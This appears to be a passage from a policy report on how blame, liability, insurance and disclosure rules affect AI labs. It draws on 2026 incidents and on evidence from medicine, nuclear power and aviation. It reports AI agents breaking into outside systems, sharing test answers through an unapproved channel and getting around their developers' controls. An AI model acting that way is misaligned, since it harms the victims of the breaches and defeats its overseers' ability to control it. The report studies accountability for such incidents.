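In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By November the government was planning tighter rules for AI.

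The breach could have embarrassed the Australian government, which was responsible for protecting the portal. Ministers instead directed attention to OpenAI by planning new rules for AI companies. The case suggests that a government may react strongly to a small loss if the breached system is sensitive enough. Australians could easily imagine what a more destructive agent might have done with access to health data.

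### How the four forecasts did

The forecast that the nearest person takes the blame was a poor guide to the Hugging Face case. No one at OpenAI was singled out as Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was after Uber's fatal 2018 crash. Hundreds of agents were acting without close supervision, so the public had no single operator to watch on video. Some employees had seen warning signs, but OpenAI did not name them, and the attorneys general wanted to protect staff who reported problems.

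The same forecast was more accurate about contractors. OpenAI and Meta attributed the error to Irregular as soon as they disclosed their incidents, and states and senators paid much less attention to these break-ins than to the attack on Hugging Face. Having a contractor to blame may have protected the labs, although it did not protect Anthropic from the FTC. The break-ins were also smaller and simpler than the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to know how much difference the contractor made.

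The evidence most strongly suggests that people would blame the company that built the system. Republicans, Democrats and the nonprofit all blamed OpenAI, even though nobody had told its agents to attack anyone. Carro and Lagnado's participants had reacted similarly.

OpenAI was unusually easy to blame, however, because it trained the models, chose the tests and ran the network, which made it both developer and deployer. In the invented incident, three different companies do those jobs. The Hugging Face attack shows that people will blame a lab for its own experiments, but not how they would divide the blame between a lab and a careless customer.

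OpenAI has also not yet had to pay for the attack. No court has ruled on whether it is liable, and the victim has not sued. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). These incidents are therefore much stronger evidence that the lab will be blamed than that it will pay.

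Altman received plenty of personal criticism. Attorneys general named him in their announcements, and Hawley demanded answers from him. But California and LASST sued only OpenAI's corporate entities, and prosecutors have not announced criminal charges against any executive over the attack. This fits the pattern of earlier disasters, but it is weak evidence because few people would expect a chief executive to go to prison over a break-in that did limited damage.

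The forecast that blame would spread until nobody was responsible was mostly wrong about whom officials blamed in public. They concentrated on OpenAI, even though OpenAI described a problem for the whole industry and Casar also criticised the outside software. The forecast could still prove right about legal responsibility. Several authorities are investigating, but each has limited powers. If the lawsuits fail, the public may know which company's agents attacked Hugging Face without any court holding that company responsible.

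### How a deadly incident might differ

If an agent killed people, their families would have much stronger negligence claims than businesses that had lost only money. The families would also be less likely than Hugging Face to accept computing power or a business partnership instead of suing. Prosecutors could consider manslaughter, which in many states requires recklessness or gross carelessness but not an intention to break into a computer. That would make a case against an executive easier to imagine, although the Fukushima acquittals show how hard it could still be to prove.

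Investigators might also have more power. State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require labs to report only "critical safety incidents", such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Media Monitor*. The $10 billion loss in the invented incident would be well above the damage threshold, while the attack on Hugging Face was far below both thresholds.

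But a deadly failure would probably involve more organisations than OpenAI's tests did. If an agent shut down a hospital's equipment, for example, the hospital would have to explain why it had no working backup, and its suppliers and regulators would face questions too. The public would have more reason to demand that somebody be punished, but each organisation could more easily blame another.

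## Does the prospect of blame make labs spend more on safety?

OpenAI tightened its testing after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which was too late to prevent the harm. Blame would be more useful if the prospect of it led labs to spend money on safety beforehand. Economists have a standard argument that companies do spend in advance, and the same reasoning explains when they will not.

### The deterrence argument

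According to deterrence theory, a company takes any precaution that costs less than the liability it avoids. Suppose the lab in the invented incident could have spent $20 million to make its agent ask a person before deleting anything, and that this would have cut the chance of the $10 billion loss from 1% to 0.1%. The precaution would have prevented $90 million of harm on average, far more than it cost.

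How much the precaution saves the lab depends on how much of the loss it expects to pay. If it expects to owe only its 20% share, $2 billion, the precaution saves it just $18 million, and it would rather take the risk. If it expects joint and several liability to leave it owing $7.95 billion, the precaution saves it about $72 million. If it expects the contractor to take all the blame, the precaution saves it nothing.

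Labs cannot be sure how much of the blame they would bear. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" on their own, and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

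Blame can deter a company even if no court makes it pay, because customers and staff may leave. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear a lawsuit's damage to their reputation more than the money they might lose.

### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell described the main weakness of deterrence in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which is that a company cannot lose more than it has. If a disaster would cost far more than that, the company ignores the part it could never pay and spends too little on prevention. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since much of the benefit would go to the victims.

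Ramakrishnan imagines a lab with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The risk is 2% if the lab does nothing, and it can choose among three safety programmes to reduce it. Under strict liability the lab would lose all its assets in a disaster, so a 1% risk costs it $50 million on average, compared with $2 billion for society.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Lab's average loss | Lab's total cost | Society's total cost |
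|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

The lab picks the basic programme because its own total is lowest there. Society would be much better off with the comprehensive one.

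Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives a lab that a disaster could bankrupt better incentives than strict liability does, because a careful lab can avoid paying damages. The company's chief lawyer can then tell its executives that better testing might save it from bankruptcy. That would not be true under strict liability, because the company would owe damages however careful it had been.

The example only partly supports this. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the lab upgrades, because that programme costs $50 million and removes its liability, while the basic programme costs it $60 million. But if courts accept only the comprehensive programme, the lab would have to spend $200 million to avoid a cost of $60 million, so it stays with the basic one. A court that weighed costs against benefits would demand the comprehensive programme, because the last $150 million of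 spending prevents $800 million of harm on average. In this case, the right legal standard leads the lab to choose the least safe of the three programmes, and a laxer standard would lead it to choose a safer one.

Labs also cannot know in advance what a jury will accept. If a lab with the basic programme is sure to lose in court, the advanced programme is cheaper only if it cuts the chance of losing to below 40%. A modest improvement in the odds of escaping liability would therefore not be enough here, although Ramakrishnan, discussing even larger losses, suggests it would be a significant incentive.

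The leading labs now have far more than $5 billion. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at about $131 billion. Under strict liability, any lab with more than $37.5 billion, including Anthropic, would choose the comprehensive programme. Under negligence, such a lab might do less, because it would have no financial reason to exceed the standard the courts set. So strict liability could give a rich lab better incentives for this particular risk.

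The judgment-proof problem remains for larger disasters. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a lab can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion, but the release that risks the larger disaster is more profitable. A lab worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either disaster, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Anthropic's cash would not change that, and Mowshowitz estimates that the company has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing.

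Regulators can avoid the problem by ordering the safer option before anything happens. Shavell used this to argue for combining liability with safety rules, and Ramakrishnan also concludes that AI needs both.

### Evidence from hospitals and data breaches

Medicine is the best-studied test of whether liability makes people more careful. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared the quality of care where doctors faced more or less risk of being sued. Of the 20 studies that looked at deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one.

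Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared active-duty soldiers, who could not sue over their treatment at American military hospitals, with their families, who could. The researchers also looked at what happened when a military hospital closed and soldiers moved to civilian hospitals, which they could sue. Doctors spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, and those patients did no worse on any outcome the researchers measured. Some of the care that liability encourages therefore seems to protect the doctor rather than the patient.

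Some evidence suggests that malpractice liability does make hospitals safer. Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Preventable complications in hospitals, such as infections, gradually became more common there than in states without new caps. The slow change is plausible because hospitals would probably let their safety efforts slip over several years.

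Liability may do more to encourage caution in AI labs than in doctors. Doctors' insurance premiums often depend little on their own track records, and few victims sue. A review of about 30,000 hospital records from New York in 1984 found 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had filed claims. By contrast, an AI disaster that left thousands of shops and workers unpaid would lead to lawsuits.

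Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubts that courts will impose strict liability, told Axios that negligence law can still push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The evidence from computer security is mixed. In IBM's 2025 survey of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches, 49% planned to spend more on security afterwards, down from 63% a year earlier. The survey covered plans rather than actual spending, and many of the organisations may have thought they already spent enough.

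American states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, which exposed the companies to blame. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the different dates to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. They could not tell how much of the reduction came from better security and how much from consumers who protected themselves after a warning.

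Legal pressure can also force a company to spend. One of Equifax's settlements over its 2017 breach required it to spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years. But the requirement came after the harm, and it is little evidence that other companies spent more because of what happened to Equifax.

Even useful security can harm the public. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) compared about 3,000 American hospitals and found that heart attack patients waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for a heart scan in the years after a hospital had a breach. Their death rate rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points. The researchers suspected that new security steps had slowed the staff, though they did not observe this directly.

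### The nuclear operators' inspection body

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies realised that one badly run plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

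INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including staff from other companies' plants. It grades the plant and reports the result privately to the company. The chief executives also meet every year and learn how their plants compare, which embarrasses those whose plants rank lowest. The companies' mutual insurer considers the grades too, so a poor one can cost a company money.

The institute's influence had limits. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from other companies worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised it for years without much effect. In 1987 federal regulators shut it down after finding operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

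American reactors became more reliable over the same period. Their output rose from about 56% of the maximum in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s, and unplanned automatic shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably contributed, but regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and a plant that rarely breaks down earns more. Hausman (2014) found that safety did not get worse, and improved by some measures, when plants passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Much of what made the plants safer may therefore have been profitable anyway.

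AI labs share some of the nuclear companies' interest in one another's safety. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). This had already begun to happen, because the FTC was investigating Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

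But the labs compete much harder than the nuclear companies did. In 1979 most American power companies had local monopolies, so they could share safety methods with each other without losing customers. A lab that delays a model may lose customers within weeks. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry slows down too.

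Nuclear companies also share the cost of one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every American reactor owner can owe more than $150 million per reactor. An AI lab would owe nothing for a rival's disaster, and might even gain customers if people blamed the rival rather than AI in general. A shared fund like the nuclear one would give labs a direct reason to inspect one another, though someone would still need the power to stop a lab that ignored the results.

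### Changes at the labs in 2026

OpenAI made its largest changes after people had started to blame it. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for completing tasks. From 20 September to 1 October it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited internet access.

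*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes changes OpenAI had made by November. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test whether they can be contained. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

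These measures would partly address the failures behind the Hugging Face attack, in which agents reached the internet and OpenAI missed the early signs. The halt system helps only if someone notices a problem and gives the order, so it depends on the monitoring. Safety cases depend on reviewers being willing to reject a weak argument when the company wants to release a model.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next major model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). It also suspended some hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning after its models broke out of test environments. Anthropic warned investors that more delays like this could hold back its revenue and let competitors get ahead.

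Anthropic clearly knows that it might have to pay for what its agents do. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) described a draft of the filing, which warned of claims from customers and users over rogue agents. Anthropic acknowledged that its agents' independence makes errors more serious. Free Press Journal gives deleted data and financial transactions as examples of damage that could be hard to undo, which is close to the invented incident. The company also said that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate".

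A warning to investors is weak evidence that a company has changed its behaviour. When American companies sell shares, they list every risk they can think of to avoid blame, because shareholders can sue over any they leave out. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that it will make sacrifices for security, but the filing does not show that fear of lawsuits was the reason.

### Insurers

Insurance could weaken deterrence, because an insured lab does not pay the whole cost of a disaster. But it could strengthen deterrence if insurers inspected labs and charged careless ones more. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk, not only on whether they follow the rules. A company with good records of its safety work may get cheaper insurance and face less liability.

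Many insurers have instead tried to avoid AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance contracts, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers normally rely on most customers not having a claim at the same time, and they worry that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers on the same day.

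The labs have limited insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, which would pay less than 4% of the $7.95 billion the lab could owe in the invented incident. Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also said the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

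Without insurance, a lab has more of its own money at stake, so it has more reason to be careful, up to the point where it would go bankrupt. Exclusions could also put pressure on labs through their customers. A payments company whose insurer won't cover an agent's mistakes may refuse to buy the agent, or insist that the lab promise to cover the losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic has already made some such promises without an upper limit. But if insurers leave the market entirely, labs lose an outside inspector with its own money at risk. A few specialist firms, including Armilla and AIUC, assess AI systems and then insure them, though on a much smaller scale than a disaster would require.

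### Regulation, conviction and customers

Labs have reasons besides blame to spend money on safety. The law requires some of them to. Many of their founders and staff believe that AI could be extremely dangerous, and Anthropic's founders describe the company to investors as "deeply values-driven". Business customers want agents that do not delete their records, and Ortutay observes that Anthropic emphasises safety to attract them.

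The timing of OpenAI's changes helps separate these explanations. In June 2026 OpenAI already had monitors that could have caught the attack, but it did not use them on those tests. California's AI safety law was already in force, the staff presumably held much the same beliefs as they did in August, and customers already wanted reliable products. Yet OpenAI made the changes only after the attack and after the state attorneys general had told it to stop such tests.

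Other things besides blame changed in July. OpenAI learned that hundreds of its agents could cooperate and break into another company, and a lab that cared only about safety would have reacted to that too. The second pause followed the discovery of a new problem with internet access, which gave OpenAI a practical reason to stop. Officials were also threatening new laws, so OpenAI may have hoped to avoid regulation more than blame, although blame was a large part of why officials wanted them.

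Comparing OpenAI with labs that nobody blamed would help separate the effect of blame from the effect of knowing about the attack. Those labs could also read about it, so if knowledge alone explains OpenAI's changes, they should have tightened their own tests about as much. If they did little until their own incidents became public, blame would be the better explanation. For now, it seems likely that blame made OpenAI act faster and on a larger scale, but it is unclear from the evidence how much OpenAI would have done anyway.

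Anthropic's delay fits the other explanations better. The company said the delay was meant to prevent the theft of its models and other intellectual property. A company could want that for commercial reasons or because it feared misuse of its models. Mowshowitz doubts that the filing accurately reflects Anthropic's convictions. He thinks the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business to investors.

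### Spending that protects the lab more than the public

A company that fears blame can spend money on preventing harm or on protecting itself from the consequences. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the spending would still help if nobody could sue. OpenAI's halt system would still help because it can stop a dangerous agent, but a contract that limits what a customer can recover would not. Neither would insurance for directors and executives, which Sellers reports is getting more expensive for Anthropic.

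Better security protects both the public and the company's most valuable property, because thieves who stole a powerful model could use it for attacks or sell it to a competitor. Suspending a risky hacking test prevents an immediate accident, but the lab may then know less about what the model can do when it is released.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI companies should publish a second document for the public. The imbalance is partly a result of securities law, which exists to protect investors and so gives companies a legal reason to warn them in detail.

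In the invented incident, the lab's documentation mentioned the deletions in a paragraph that cost almost nothing to write. The paragraph would help the lab's lawyers, but it did not stop the agent. Requiring a person to approve each deletion would have cost $20 million and probably saved the records. If courts treat a written warning as reasonable care, labs will have good reason to write more warnings. They are more likely to pay for human approval if they expect a jury to ask why the agent could delete the backups at all.

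## Does the prospect of blame make labs disclose or conceal?

In the invented incident, the lab's own tests had shown the agent deleting data, and the victims' lawyers would use those tests to prove that the lab knew of the fault. The prospect of blame can therefore discourage a lab from looking for dangers, writing them down or telling anyone about them. But it can also encourage openness, because careful testing helps a lab defend itself and courts may punish a cover-up more harshly than the original mistake.

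### Why a lab might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that any company with a potentially dangerous product has a reason to avoid testing it. A bad result can put off customers even if nobody sues. If somebody sues, the result helps them show that the product can cause the kind of harm they suffered, which may otherwise be hard to prove. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, and a jury can award punitive damages if the company consciously ignored it. A purely self-interested company would therefore test less. If it found something worrying anyway, it would have reason to stop investigating and keep quiet.

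In other industries, regulators limit this temptation by requiring companies to test their products or report defects. No American regulator has comparable power over AI labs. Ramakrishnan doesn't claim that labs care only about money, but thinks it unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers. The labs' silence would also do more damage than other manufacturers' silence, because most of the people able to discover the dangers of frontier AI work for the labs.

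Under strict liability, labs would still have reason to avoid leaving evidence. Victims could win compensation without showing what the lab knew, but they would still use that knowledge to seek punitive damages. They would also still have to prove that the lab's model caused the harm, so the lab would gain even more from a lack of evidence on that point. For example, publishing a model for anyone to download is riskier than offering it only through the lab's own servers, and it leaves less evidence because the servers keep records. If criminals use a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model it was. Under negligence, the lab at least has to worry that a jury will consider it careless to have published the model.

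On the other hand, a lab that has done no testing has little to say in its own defence, and not knowing about a danger does not help it much if a jury decides that it should have known. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI could cite a published scorecard as evidence that GPT-4o had passed its safety tests. But test results help a lab's defence most when they are good, so a lab has more reason to run the tests it expects to pass than the ones it might fail.

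Hiding a bad result is also risky. Joe Sullivan of Uber was convicted of concealing a breach, and a judge penalised Tesla over crash data it had told the victims did not exist. How much that risk deters a lab depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a lab $20 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and getting caught hiding it would cost $100 million. Hiding it is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 20%. An attack on another company is likely to come out, since the victim may notice it. A worrying test result that only a few employees have seen is much easier to hide, although it may be the more useful warning.

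### How lawyers shape data breach investigations

Companies that have suffered data breaches face a similar choice, and many let lawyers run the investigation. American courts normally cannot force a company to reveal confidential communications with its lawyers, or documents prepared because it expected a lawsuit. If the lawyers hire the security experts, these protections may also cover the experts' findings.

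*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

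Court rulings seem to have made lawyers more cautious about written reports. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing it. One lawyer obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the ruling and in fewer than 25% afterward. Lawyers have some reason to be cautious. According to Jenner & Block's *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*, courts had ordered companies to hand over their consultants' material in nine of the twelve cases Greenwald examined. The companies that kept theirs secret had paid for two separate investigations, one to advise their lawyers and the other to fix the problem.

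Lawyers who do allow a report on a breach often control what goes into it. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs and to leave out their recommendations. If they suggested nine improvements and the client made only three, the other six could become evidence against the client after the next breach. That is sensible legal advice, but it can leave the company's engineers without a written list of what to fix. A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days about whether the report could call a particular server vulnerable.

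Lawyers were also more willing to ask for a report when the company's security had been good. Insurers and regulators who rely on these reports would therefore see too few of the worst failures. Interviews cannot show how common any of these practices is, and Schwarcz and colleagues did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches afterwards. Still, staff who never receive an explanation of a failure are less likely to prevent the next one.

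In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) warn that greater liability could bring the same habits to AI. Because insurers have little data on AI accidents and no reliable way to judge which safeguards work, they might send in lawyers to protect a lab from lawsuits without making its systems much safer.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is partly a counterexample. OpenAI reported that it had run the test without ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, and that adding them could reduce its models' tendency to attack computer systems during the test more than a hundredfold. It also published some of the agents' written reasoning, including one agent's description of its own actions as "arguably unauthorized". Many breach lawyers would have advised against publishing either. But OpenAI had less to gain from secrecy by then,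 because everybody knew its agents had attacked Hugging Face and fifteen states had told it to keep its records.

### Reporting systems in aviation and hospitals

Aviation encourages people to report mistakes by limiting punishment. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after the crew misunderstood the landing instructions, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning everyone else.

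The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports, which it shares only after removing the names. The FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for a violation it learns of in some other way if they reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection covers only unintentional violations that involved no crime or accident, and only pilots with no other recent violations.

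The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people will use it. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot show how often each kind of mistake happens. A clearer comparison comes from Denmark, which in 2001 required air traffic controllers to report incidents and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, of the country's air traffic service, wrote that reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it. Controllers would probably have kept the additional incidents to themselves otherwise, though the rise does not prove that flying became safer.

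These rules protect individuals, but an AI lab is more like an airline. Under a separate FAA programme, an airline can usually avoid a fine if it reports its own unintentional violation before the agency finds out and then fixes the cause. FAA inspectors can check whether the airline has done so, but no equivalent inspectors oversee American AI labs.

Evidence from hospitals is more mixed. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Other causes may explain some of the fall, because claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with others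 that had not. Claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and none did worse.

Most American states have apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, although many protect only expressions of sympathy and not admissions of fault. Ho and Liu (2011) found that these laws sped up settlements and reduced payments most for severe injuries. But McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), using more detailed records from a large insurer, found that the laws did not generally reduce malpractice risk, and that non-surgeons became more likely to be sued.

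One possible reason is that an apology can alert patients to an error without offering them anything else, and they can then look for other evidence and sue. The hospital programmes also offered an explanation and, where the hospital was at fault, money. OpenAI's treatment of Hugging Face was closer to these programmes because it combined an admission with practical help. Hugging Face did not sue, but it said this was because it lacked the resources.

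### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

Outsiders were the first to reveal several of the 2026 incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German wiki | May | Outside researchers published a report on 4 September, and OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the incident |
| OpenAI's agents used the software library RubyGems to share test answers | May | Outside researchers found it before OpenAI disclosed it |
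| Models from four labs broke into real systems during Irregular's tests | May | Irregular told the labs in late July. Anthropic disclosed its cases at the end of July, OpenAI and Meta by 7 August, and Google around 18 September |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible |
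| Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a software project during a British government test | July | The AI Security Institute reported it in early August |
| Six more OpenAI cases | Various dates | OpenAI disclosed them on 16 September |
| Four more OpenAI cases | Various dates | OpenAI had disclosed them by 16 October |

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers who found the wiki incident counted roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used the site's edit history to reconstruct deleted pages. OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to other unintended internet use it had already described publicly. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

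There was indeed no standard, and thousands of odd posts on an abandoned website may have seemed harmless. But in both the wiki incident and the Hugging Face attack, agents communicated through an unapproved channel. If other labs had known about the wiki, they would have had reason to look for the same behaviour. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki because it feared blame or because it misjudged the incident's importance. Some of the delay over the Hugging Face attack was clearly due to poor communication inside OpenAI.

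The Irregular break-ins became public slowly, even though all four labs used the same contractor. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the firm eventually confirmed Google as the fourth lab, and that it had told the affected labs in late July. So it presumably knew about Google's case on 7 August, when it refused to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. A contractor may owe its clients confidentiality, but the result was misleading because, as Constantin points out, the public heard about a series of separate breakouts, which made the models look harder to control, when the common cause was a badly configured test.

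OpenAI became more open after the researchers exposed the wiki incident. Less than two weeks later, it published six cases, which Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. It also introduced a process for reporting safety problems inside the company, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

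By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. In this period, criticism for keeping quiet seems to have led to more disclosure, though OpenAI still decided which cases to publish.

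A lab that publishes a lot can look more dangerous than one that publishes little. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference is weak evidence of whose agents behave better, because Anthropic may have described more of its failures. Companies also gave METR two cases on condition of anonymity, which suggests that some will share more if nobody can trace the cases to them.

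Labs may also find it harder to notice incidents, and a disclosure rule cannot help with those they miss. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

### What OpenAI gave California

California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents and obstructing the state's investigation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, which Smalley quotes, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described only some of the incidents and only in general terms.

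OpenAI replied that its effort to explain the incidents had been "extensive and transparent". It cited its technical report, the outside investigation, its notices to affected organisations and its disclosure framework. It said it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information.

Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI published a great deal about the Hugging Face attack, but the state wanted details of every incident. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, fewer than a quarter of the 80, although the two figures may not count the same kind of event. According to *Media Monitor*, OpenAI also restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see for their independent report and kept the final say over what they published.

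A company can have good reasons to redact documents, which may name victims or describe unfixed security flaws. But OpenAI could have asked to show California such details in confidence. No court has decided whether its answers were adequate, and the lawsuit gives the state another way to demand internal documents.

OpenAI's alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control became one of the most damaging claims in the complaint. A cautious lawyer at another lab might draw the unhelpful lesson that the lab should not keep such a count. But the complaint also gives labs a reason to cooperate, because California treats OpenAI's thin answers as further evidence of wrongdoing.

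### What state laws require labs to report

OpenAI probably had no duty under AI law to disclose any of this. The known incidents fell far below the casualty and damage thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws. According to *Media Monitor*, those laws also cover deception that significantly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Only California's law was in force when the incidents happened, because the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

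California's law covers deception only when a model uses it against its own developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, and only if the behaviour also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This rule is the best argument that the law covers the Hugging Face attack, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but a lab could argue that agents looking for test answers did not meet these conditions. It would be even harder to argue that the law covers the wiki posts or the Irregular break-ins.

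The penalties are also small for a large lab. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California can fine a lab at most $1 million. If a lab expected a report to cost it $20 million in lawsuits and lost sales, the fine alone would not persuade it to report. California gives labs 15 days to report an incident and New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These deadlines matter only if the lab accepts that the incident must be reported.

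A high reporting threshold can be justified because agents make many harmless mistakes, and officials could miss a serious warning among thousands of trivial reports. But investigators learn a lot from near misses, as the United crew's experience before the Dulles crash shows. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required broader incident reports and annual audits. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires outside audits, starting in 2028.

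### What the remedies would cost

Lawmakers could require labs to report less serious incidents, such as any case in which an agent enters an outside system without permission. Such a rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the Irregular break-ins, and it would give officials the data that Schwarcz and Wolff think is missing. But it would create more paperwork and might lead labs to monitor less, because a lab cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The rule would therefore need to come with a duty to monitor and test. Ramakrishnan similarly concludes that the law should require labs to investigate risks and let independent parties check that they do it properly.

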